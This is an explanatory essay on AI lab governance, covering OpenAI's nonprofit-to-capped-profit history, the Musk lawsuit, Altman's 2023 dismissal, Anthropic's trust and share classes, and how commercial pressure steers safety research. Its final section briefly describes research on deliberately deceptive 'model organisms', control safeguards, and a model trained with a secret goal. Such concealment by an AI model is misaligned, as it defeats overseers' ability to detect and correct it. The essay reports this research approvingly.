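By the middle of July 2017, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all doubted that OpenAI could stay a nonprofit. On 13 July Brockman met Musk to discuss a merger with Cerebras, and the conversation turned to OpenAI's own structure. That evening Brockman sent notes on the meeting to Shivon Zilis, the go-between for Musk and OpenAI. He wrote that Musk thought the nonprofit structure "may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later, Sutskever listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among the coming tasks in his regular update.

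OpenAI's program beat the best human players at one-on-one Dota on 11 August. That night Musk wrote that it was time for the next step and called the win "the triggering event". The founders then spent about six weeks negotiating the terms of a company. Brockman and Sutskever wanted to start with well over $100 million because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much.

They agreed that they needed capital but argued about who would be in charge. According to Zilis's notes from late August, Brockman and Sutskever's only non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk wanted 50 to 60 percent of the shares. OpenAI says he told the others he didn't care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called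 Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

Musk said he did not intend to stay in control. In an email of 13 September he proposed appointing four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but the board would grow to 12 members or, more probably, 16. With 16 members, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, and he thought he should probably lose if everyone else on the board opposed him.

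This plan had a weakness that is not mentioned in the published emails. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment. Once Musk had filled his four of the seven seats, he would have had a majority, and his appointees could have blocked every addition that would end it. He may not have intended to do this, but his promise to give up control would have depended on the consent of people he had chosen.

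Sutskever and Brockman withdrew on 20 September, in an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want that control, they wrote, but during the negotiation he had shown them how much it mattered to him. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, though he also said he hated the job. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and said it made no sense to create a structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose.

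They also wrote that they could not fully trust Altman's judgement in the negotiation, because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

The two founders admitted that the idea of a financial return in two or three years had influenced their decisions. They had not pressed Musk on control because they thought their equity was good enough, "so why worry?" Altman's 2015 design had kept researchers' wealth separate from the lab's results to prevent this. Yet the prospect of shares had affected their judgement about who should control AGI before the company existed or any outside investor had made a demand. To their credit, they caught the mistake themselves, though only when they were already considering their final commitment.

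Musk replied nine minutes later that they could leave and start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and within two days Brockman and Sutskever had said they wanted to keep it too.

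### The search for money in early 2018

OpenAI's leaders had kept the nonprofit but still had to fund it. On 22 September Zilis reported to Musk that Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Altman also mentioned that "Holden", presumably Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disliked the move towards a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman suggested $100 million, but Holden had not firmly committed to anything.

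The next idea was an initial coin offering, in which an organisation sells digital tokens to the public. In January 2018 Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about possible unintended effects. Ten days later, on 31 January, Musk refused to support the offering, which he expected to cause a massive loss of credibility for OpenAI and everyone else involved. In the same message he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

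Brockman answered that evening with a case for expanding OpenAI. He called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI had to "try our best to remain a non-profit", since its duty should be to humanity, and put more effort into safety. He wrote that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race to the finish. But he also reported that potential backers had expressed some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments".

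Wealthy people may have had good reasons not to donate more. A donor loses the money if the project fails to produce AGI and gains no more than anyone else if it succeeds. An investor takes the same risk for the chance of a large return. Some people who would donate $1 million might well invest $50 million, but a nonprofit could not accept the larger sum as an investment.

Karpathy wrote to Musk, also on 31 January, that OpenAI was "burning cash" and that its funding model could not reach the scale needed to compete seriously with Google. He added that publishing its research might make things worse, because Google could copy any advance almost immediately and run it on far more computers. He considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, but he thought that building a product would take attention away from research and that investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions".

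Karpathy wrote in an email that he preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla. Under his plan, OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla achieve full self-driving within two or three years, and the money from selling more vehicles would then pay for AI research on Google's scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and wrote that Karpathy was exactly right. According to OpenAI, Musk offered an immediate $1 billion budget that would then grow exponentially, but the staff did not want to work at Tesla.

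The plan had a more serious flaw, which Sutskever and Brockman had identified four months earlier, when they expected any purchase of Cerebras to go through Tesla. Tesla's duty to maximise its shareholders' returns does not match OpenAI's mission. OpenAI was founded so that no giant company would control AGI, but the plan would have made it part of one, with a research budget that depended on car sales. The timetable was also optimistic, as Tesla was not selling a car that could drive itself unsupervised by 2021.

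Musk left the board in February 2018. At a farewell meeting, he told the staff that if they saw a way to raise billions of dollars a year, they should pursue it, and said he would do advanced AI research at Tesla. On 26 December, he said OpenAI had a zero percent chance of being relevant beside Google unless it changed dramatically. He thought it needed billions a year immediately, and that several hundred million dollars would not be enough.

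Nine days earlier, Altman had told him that OpenAI should have enough money for about the next two years, "even with aggressive growth", though some of that money may have come from the investors it was already signing up. OpenAI had been renting computers from Google, even though its founders had created the lab to keep Google from being first. In the same message, Altman said he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft.

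### OpenAI LP and the hundredfold cap

In March 2018, two months after Brockman wrote that OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit, Altman was working on a way to offer investors a limited return. Zilis told Musk that four or five large corporations were interested in a version that capped returns at 50 times their investment. They seemed willing to accept the cap "just for access reasons", presumably to be close to the technology.

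The result was OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the nonprofit's board. When OpenAI (2019) announced it on 11 March, the cap on returns for the first round of investors had risen to 100 times their investment, which the company called "commensurate with the risks". It expected lower caps in later rounds. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and if the stake earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. The first investors included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who also sat on the nonprofit's board.

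In the announcement, OpenAI said that the most dramatic AI systems use the most computing power and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years. It wanted to raise more capital while still serving its mission, and it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance. Altman had been more direct in the draft he sent to Musk five days earlier, writing, "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit." He also wrote that OpenAI had considered becoming an ordinary for-profit but feared this would mean giving up its mission. Neither statement appears in the published version.

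Altman told Musk that all the investors understood "they should never expect a profit". He probably meant that the company would put its mission first and might never pay them, since a cap of 100 times their investment would be unnecessary if they expected no profit at all. In the announcement, OpenAI said it was focusing exclusively on new technology, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI.

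The cap addresses one of the two worries behind the 2015 design but does very little about the other. If AGI produced enormous wealth, most of it would go to a charity rather than a few shareholders. OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe investors and staff, so by its own forecast the cap would apply in that case. But until an investment has grown a hundredfold, the investor gains as much from each extra dollar of profit as an ordinary shareholder would, so the cap gives nobody a reason to delay a release. It also does not affect corporations that invest for access, because the cap does not count access as a return.

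Karpathy had warned about investor pressure a year before the announcement. Musk, who became the structure's best-known critic, was slow to object. When he saw the news in March 2019, he only asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. OpenAI says it offered him shares several times and that he declined. In October 2022, after OpenAI reached a valuation of $20 billion, he texted Altman that he had provided most of the early money and that "this is a bait and switch". Altman agreed that it felt bad, but said OpenAI had seen no other way to get the capital it needed and still preserve a way to give AGI to humanity.

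### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, and the case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by using donations given for a public purpose for something else. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, he asked the court to remove Altman, reverse OpenAI's conversion and award about $150 billion to a charitable trust rather than to him. Other reports put the sum at $134 billion.

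Musk told the jury that the case was simple: "it's not OK to steal a charity." OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he was suing because he could not have sole control. Its lawyers also argued that his donations had no conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

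The emails give each side some support. Brockman's notes of July 2017 support OpenAI's case because they show that Musk accepted the idea of a for-profit, though not that he would have accepted the company OpenAI later became. Brockman wrote them on the day of the meeting, long before any lawsuit, for someone who worked with both sides. Musk's reply to "Honest Thoughts" supports his own case because he told the others plainly that he would not pay for them to create a start-up. That was at least one condition on his funding, though he set it after giving much of his money.

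Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, the kind of gain that the 2015 design was meant to rule out. The stake doesn't prove that he acted for money, and most of its value came years after the decisions of 2017 and 2018.

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it the same day and said substantial evidence supported it. The law allowed three years for the claim about the charitable trust and two for the claim about unjust enrichment. The cut-off dates were therefore August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

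Musk testified that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. His own messages make this hard to accept in full. Altman had sent him the plan for OpenAI LP in March 2019, and Musk had complained of a bait and switch in October 2022. Musk could reply that a capped-profit company under a charity's control seemed tolerable in 2019, and that the betrayal came later. But if taking investors broke the founding promise, as he argued, he already had reason to sue when OpenAI first took them.

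The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had wronged its donors. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal analysis based on the court's docket, explains that the verdict form told jurors to stop if they found that the claims were late, so they never considered whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether anyone had broken it. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" in a post quoted in Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He is right that there was no ruling on the merits, but that doesn't mean he would have won on them. A Fortune journalist quoted by Goldman wrote during the trial that most legal analysts thought his case was weak.

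Musk immediately said he would appeal, but he had not filed as of Mondaq's analysis, which covers events up to 10 August 2026. A party normally cannot appeal until the court has decided every claim, and this case has a second phase about competition law. On 19 May Musk asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost so that he could appeal early, but the judge had not granted it by August. Some of the confusion in the press comes from a separate trade secrets lawsuit in which his company xAI has appealed.

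In the second phase, Musk and xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, for instance by limiting the ability of OpenAI's investors to back its rivals. The judge has expressed doubt about these claims because competition in AI is fierce. OpenAI also has counterclaims. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported that in July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a retired federal judge, to mediate, so the parties may settle before any higher court considers what a charity like OpenAI owes its donors.

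### Could OpenAI have avoided investors?

If OpenAI had to build AGI before Google, donations were almost certainly not enough. Its leaders disagreed about whether they could raise tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but nobody in the published emails proposed a way to raise billions in gifts. Even Karnofsky's possible $100 million would have covered only one percent of Sutskever's upper estimate. We can't know what a full fundraising campaign would have raised, because OpenAI's leaders began designing a for-profit within weeks of recognising the cost. But Brockman's report of his talks with wealthy people is fairly strong evidence that donations would have fallen short, since he wanted OpenAI to remain a nonprofit when he wrote it.

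Donations can also make an organization dependent on its donors. Musk was the largest donor anyone has named, and in September 2017 he withheld money to make the others commit to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit. Many people would consider that a good condition, but a donor with worse aims could have used the same threat.

Government funding was the option the founders explored least. In July 2017 Brockman sketched a path for OpenAI from a nonprofit to a for-profit and finally to a "Government project", dated "when: ??". The emails show no sign that he or anyone else asked a government to pay for the computers. Sutskever's comparison with particle accelerators suggests that they might have considered it, because governments pay for the largest accelerators, some of which have cost billions. But physicists had decades of results to show officials. In 2017 OpenAI had a program that played a simplified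 video game, and few governments would have spent $10 billion on that basis. Public funding would also have given one state a strong claim to control AGI, which the founders would have liked no better than control by Google.

OpenAI could have afforded a smaller research aim. At $300,000 each, 50 researchers cost $15 million a year, so $135 million would have supported them for nine years, not counting offices and computers. They could have worked on alignment, tested other laboratories' systems or advised governments. OpenAI rejected this sort of role. In the charter that Altman sent to Musk in April 2018, OpenAI said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence what AGI does to society, and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

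That judgement made investors necessary. One argument for it is that Sutskever's point about big experiments also applies to safety research. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the largest systems, and an organisation that has none must ask a competitor for permission to study theirs. But the charter contains no argument for the claim, and the people who made it had founded a laboratory to build AGI and would have had to abandon that ambition if they were wrong.

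## Legal structures meant to keep investors from deciding

A laboratory can take investors' money without letting them run it, by separating the right to a share of the profits from the right to choose the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. DeepMind's founders, OpenAI and Anthropic have all tried some version of this. But investors and staff also have power outside the charter, because investors can refuse to put in more money and staff can resign.

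### DeepMind inside Google

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders gave up their shares, and in return Google agreed to set up an ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. The board met at SpaceX's offices in 2015, with Musk attending, and there is no public record of a second meeting. Google never published a list of the board's members. As far as is publicly known, the board could give advice but could not dismiss an executive or block a product.

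DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating with Google for legal independence under a structure like a charity's. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Musk had made much the same objection when he tried to stop the sale. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks and that Hassabis had told his staff the month before.

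DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power. Google owned the company, so it could appoint or dismiss anyone there, and it also paid for the research. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off a debt of £1.1 billion. An independent DeepMind would have needed funding on that scale, either from Google, which would no longer have controlled it, or from another backer as rich. The founders could have threatened to resign, but they would have faced the same funding problem after leaving.

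Staff who objected to military work had no more success. In 2024 about 200 of them signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations, and in February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build weapons. The signatories were a small minority and no competitor had offered to hire them all, so they were in a much weaker position than OpenAI's staff had been in November 2023.

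### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit board had the independence that DeepMind's founders wanted. It controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority. The staff had no vote, and Microsoft had no seat on the board, although it invested more than $13 billion over time.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Sutskever and three outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. By Monday the board had appointed a second interim chief executive, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

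More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter to the board. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, and they threatened to follow Altman there unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Sutskever also signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

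The directors never lost their legal power to dismiss Altman. It failed them for practical reasons, which built on one another:

1. The board controlled a company, with its name, contracts and models. It could not make the staff stay, and California law voids almost all agreements not to work for a competitor.
2. An employee who resigns alone loses colleagues, computing power and a possible fortune in shares. Most people who are angry with a board therefore stay.
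3. Microsoft removed much of that cost. It offered to match people's pay, it owned the data centres that OpenAI used, and it had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology.
4. The letter turned hundreds of private decisions into one. Every signature made it more likely that a person who left would still have the same colleagues.
5. The directors could then keep Altman out only by presiding over a nearly empty company, while the same people did the same work inside Microsoft with no charity above them.

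Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff gave even a director who cared nothing for money a reason to give in. According to the staff letter, the board had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That position is defensible, because the charity ought to end OpenAI's work if it endangered humanity. But with Microsoft's offer open, destroying the company would not have ended the work. Nobody knows how many of the letter's signatories would have left, because the board gave in first.

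The law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) conclude in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the mechanism built to hold OpenAI to its charter lost and that commercial interests prevailed. This seems right as a description of who held power, but less certain as an explanation of why the staff acted as they did.

The simplest explanation for why employees signed the letter is loyalty. Altman was popular, he had recruited many of the people who signed, and they demanded his return by name. Others point to the employees' shares. OpenAI was preparing a share sale that valued it at about $86 billion and would have let employees sell some of their stock. If the company collapsed, the sale would too, and signing the letter was the best available way to save the sale. Altman's 2015 pay scheme was meant to rule out this kind of financial interest, but OpenAI had abandoned it long before.

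The staff also had good reason to distrust the board, which had given them and Microsoft almost no explanation. In their letter, they accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI, and an employee who cared only about safety could have agreed. When they signed, they had not heard Toner's full explanation, which she gave six months later. She said, among other things, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

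We can't tell from the letter which of these motives was strongest, and many people probably had more than one. Some may have signed because nearly everyone around them had. None of the explanations quite fits Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal but said he regretted it and wanted to reunite the company. Knowing the main motive would help anyone designing a board. Directors who explained themselves might have kept enough of the staff to win if the main cause was distrust, but no explanation would have been enough if it was the shares.

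It is also doubtful that the episode was a contest between safety and profit. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the precise dynamics remain contested, though an independent review found a breakdown in trust. According to OpenAI's summary of that review, Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Two directors who had joined the board in the settlement oversaw the review, and OpenAI published only the summary. Even so, the directors who dismissed Altman did not claim at the time that they were stopping a dangerous release, so we don't know whether the staff would have rebelled if the board had been stopping one.

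### OpenAI's recapitalisation in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would run its own affairs. The nonprofit would have given up control but kept a large shareholding. Investors wanted a simpler company. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led OpenAI's 2025 funding round, reserved the right to cut its investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

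OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. The attorneys general of both states supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the plan. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and it completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held 27 percent, and other investors and employees held the remaining 47 percent. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns.

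The Foundation's power comes from its right to appoint and remove the company's directors, which does not depend on the size of its stake. Microsoft owns slightly more of the company but can't elect anyone. The attorneys general also obtained several conditions:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.
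- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to take precautions, up to halting the release of a model.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and may observe the company's board but not join it.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, had to be people who were not also directors of the company.
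- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The first condition is stricter than the ordinary law for public benefit corporations, which lets directors weigh shareholders' interests too. The conditions also give public officials a role in enforcement. Murray and Andhov point out that Musk's lawsuit, which did not get a ruling on the merits even though he could afford any lawyer, shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit rules.

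The overlap between the two boards weakens this structure. When the deal closed, every director of the Foundation except Kolter was also a director of the company. If the company's board made a reckless decision, most of the people with the power to replace it would be the ones who had made that decision. Two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board can object and ask awkward questions, but they cannot outvote the others.

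The Foundation also has more to gain from OpenAI's commercial success than the old nonprofit did. Under the cap, the charity would have profited only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, but now it gains 26 cents from every extra dollar of the company's value. Murray and Andhov wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI was preparing to list its shares at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, which would make a 26 percent stake worth up to $260 billion. Directors who want to spend that money on curing diseases have a sincere reason to dislike anything that lowers the share price, including a long delay for safety. Murray and Andhov accept that the Foundation formally controls OpenAI, but they describe the company as, in practice, a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder.

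The new structure also doesn't prevent OpenAI's employees from leaving together, the threat that defeated the board in 2023. They now have more valuable shares to protect.

### Anthropic's founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 to start the company with his sister Daniela and five colleagues. He has said the group believed that models would keep improving with more compute, and that making them safe required more than scale. Many accounts trace the departures to Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI. Amodei denies this and says it is more productive to pursue your own vision with people you trust than to argue with someone else's.

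He runs a competitor, so his account is not neutral, but it fits what the founders did next. They took investors' money from the start. Tallinn, the early DeepMind investor, led a first round of $124 million in 2021. The founders evidently agreed with OpenAI that a safety-minded laboratory must train frontier models and that donations could not pay for them, but they disagreed about who should be in charge.

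As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how this differs from an ordinary company. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to own it, their duty to shareholders would have required them to sell, because he had offered far more than their advisers said the company was worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other things and refuse such an offer.

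This allows directors to put the public first but hardly compels them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so a member of the public harmed by an AI system cannot. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the same outlet that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The few publicly traded public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, are much smaller and offer little guidance.

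Because the form relies so heavily on the directors, Anthropic created a separate body to choose most of them, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They hold a special share that pays nothing but lets them elect and remove a set number of directors.

From the beginning, critics worried that shareholders could undo the trust. Anthropic had disclosed a "failsafe" that let a supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large the supermajority had to be. If the threshold was low, a few big investors such as Amazon and Google might have reached it. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated summary of an earlier version of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, lists approval by 85 percent of the voting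 power as one of two ways to make such a change. If that is accurate, outside investors would have found it very hard to remove the trust against the founders' wishes.

Shortly before the listing, Anthropic had still not published the trust agreement. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) examined the certificate then in force and found no clause that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. The writer guessed that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the unpublished agreement.

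According to the same analysis, the trust was entitled to fill four of the seven board seats, but one of those four was vacant in early October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei, the chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie. Until the trust filled the seat, its directors could not outvote him without support from a director chosen by shareholders.

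### Who controls Anthropic after its stock market listing

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its plans to list its shares, which began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The public could buy a share of the profits but very little control, because Anthropic divides ownership and votes among five classes of stock, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

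| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with exceptions | No |
| F | The seven founders, through a joint company | 50.1 percent of the total on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
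| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The structure is very effective at keeping control from outside investors. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Their Class N shares, however, carry no general vote. An activist fund could buy every Class A share on the market and still lose every ordinary vote to the founders.

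It is less clear whether the trust can restrain the founders. Its main power is to choose directors, and it does not set strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes it as opaque and able to stop company decisions. But as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss Amodei. It would have to remove him through the board, where a majority is four of seven votes.

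Anthropic's trust may not be able to rely on a majority of the seven-member board. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors, and shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and the founders are expected to control that committee. HeadTopics appears to have rewritten another outlet's report, but two other accounts are consistent with it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also found that one of the trust's seats works differently from the rest. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee.

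If so, neither side can dismiss the chief executive alone. The trust would have to persuade the seventh director, whom the founders' committee had accepted. The founders could not fill that seat with their own candidate because the trust nominates the director. This could work well if the seventh director is careful and independent, but a friend of the founders would leave the trust in the minority.

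The founders may also be able to overrule the trust if the employees agree, according to thezvi's reading of the filing. The employees vote through their Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. A similar alliance between a popular chief executive and his staff defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, but Anthropic has written the arrangement into its rules. A vote is better than a mass resignation, and this one gives the most influence to staff who have given up the most money. But if the founders and staff both wanted to release something dangerous, the trust could not reliably stop them.

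Defenders of the arrangement can argue that someone has to make the final decisions, and that the founders have shown more concern about AI's dangers than public shareholders are likely to. The founders have also promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. But these are reasons to trust seven particular people, and one of OpenAI's founding principles was that nobody should have to rely on that kind of trust.

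According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, the seven founders each have one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. The arrangement starts to wind down if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, the company takes the share back without payment, and ordinary shareholders then elect the directors that the trust does not. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at once.

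These rules don't change what Anthropic owes its suppliers. The Tech Portal reports that its purchase and lease commitments total about $895 billion, almost entirely for computing capacity and related infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. It also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing, so it can pay its bills for now. But a long pause in selling its models would quickly become expensive, even if every director and trustee favoured it. Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, but it can afford fewer such delays as its commitments grow.

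### Laboratories that postpone products

Some newer companies hope to avoid commercial pressure by having nothing to sell. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month. Its website describes "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI system that surpasses people at a broad range of tasks. The company said this plan would insulate its work from short-term commercial pressures. It has not published any arrangement like Anthropic's trust, so outsiders know little about who could dismiss Sutskever or what his investors could do if they lost patience.

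Investors have still committed large sums. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports that Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within four months and later reached a valuation of $32 billion. The chip maker Nvidia then invested $5 billion, bringing the total raised to $8 billion. Singh also cites The Economist's count of 29 such "neolabs" founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product.

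Most neolabs are not safety organisations, and many simply want time for research. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. It already sells access to Tinker, a tool for customising AI models.

Having no product removes some kinds of pressure. A company without customers has no quarterly sales target, and competitors cannot take its market share by releasing a model a month earlier. Its researchers can abandon an idea without breaking a contract, and they can spend a year on a serious safety problem without losing revenue.

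The investors still expect to be paid eventually, and waiting raises the amount they need. If investors in a $32 billion company want a return of 20 percent a year, the company must be worth about $80 billion after five years and almost $200 billion after ten. An investor who has waited that long with no income may be less willing to accept another two years of testing when the system finally seems ready. The pressure to release it would then come when the system was most powerful and caution mattered most.

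OpenAI's history suggests that the waiting period may be short. In March 2019 it too planned to delay earning a return until it had created safe AGI, but by 2020 it was selling access to its GPT-3 model.

Delay also doesn't keep larger firms away. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025. Sutskever refused, but Meta then hired Daniel Gross, the company's co-founder and chief executive. Sutskever had enough control to prevent a sale, but like OpenAI's board, he couldn't prevent a colleague from leaving.

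How long Safe Superintelligence can resist pressure from investors depends mostly on how much compute it needs. The $8 billion it has raised would cover about six weeks of the payments Anthropic must make over the next year. If superintelligence requires spending on that scale, Sutskever will have to return to investors many times before he has anything to sell, and they can ask for more control each time. He has argued that the field again needs new ideas more than larger computers. If he is right, a small company could last for years on the money it has. He told Musk something similar in February 2016 but changed his mind the next year.

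## How commercial pressure reaches safety work inside a company

Boards and trusts decide who runs a laboratory, but its managers make the smaller decisions that shape safety work: which dangers to study, how much compute a team gets, what staff may publish, which rules to adopt, and how long to test a model before launch. Commercial pressure can influence each of these decisions even if no one tells a researcher to ignore a danger.

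### Which dangers companies study

A company chooses which questions its researchers study, so it can produce a lopsided picture of the risks even if they are excellent and report their results honestly. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examines 80 papers on safe AI development for such a pattern. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published the papers between January 2022 and July 2024, and the researchers put each one in the category that fitted it best.

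Of the 80 papers, 31 were about human feedback, which means training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Another 19 were about interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model reasons from the numbers inside it, 10 were about robustness to unusual inputs, and 9 were about evaluation. These four categories made up 69 of the papers. Only one paper dealt with "model organisms", AI systems that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned to test safety methods on them. No papers covered the dangers of AI systems interacting with each other or "control", meaning safeguards that should work even if a model is misaligned.

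Delaney and colleagues then asked what a company gains from each kind of research besides safety. Human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful, so a company would pay for it even if it didn't care about safety. Model organisms do little to improve a product, and a paper about a deceptive AI may alarm the public and encourage regulation. It could also make the company easier to sue, because a court is more likely to find a firm negligent if it can be shown to have known how its product might be unsafe. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise against the research.

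The counts are rough because they leave out unpublished work, and the study's selection method missed some of DeepMind's research on interacting systems. The study also predates the current models, and one of its forecasts looks too pessimistic. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms to remain unattractive to companies, though they thought Anthropic might continue working on them anyway. Anthropic did continue, and in 2025 its researchers published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, for which they trained a model with a secret goal and challenged other teams to find it. Commercial incentives alone evidently don't determine what research a company does, at least when it recruits people partly on its reputation for safety.

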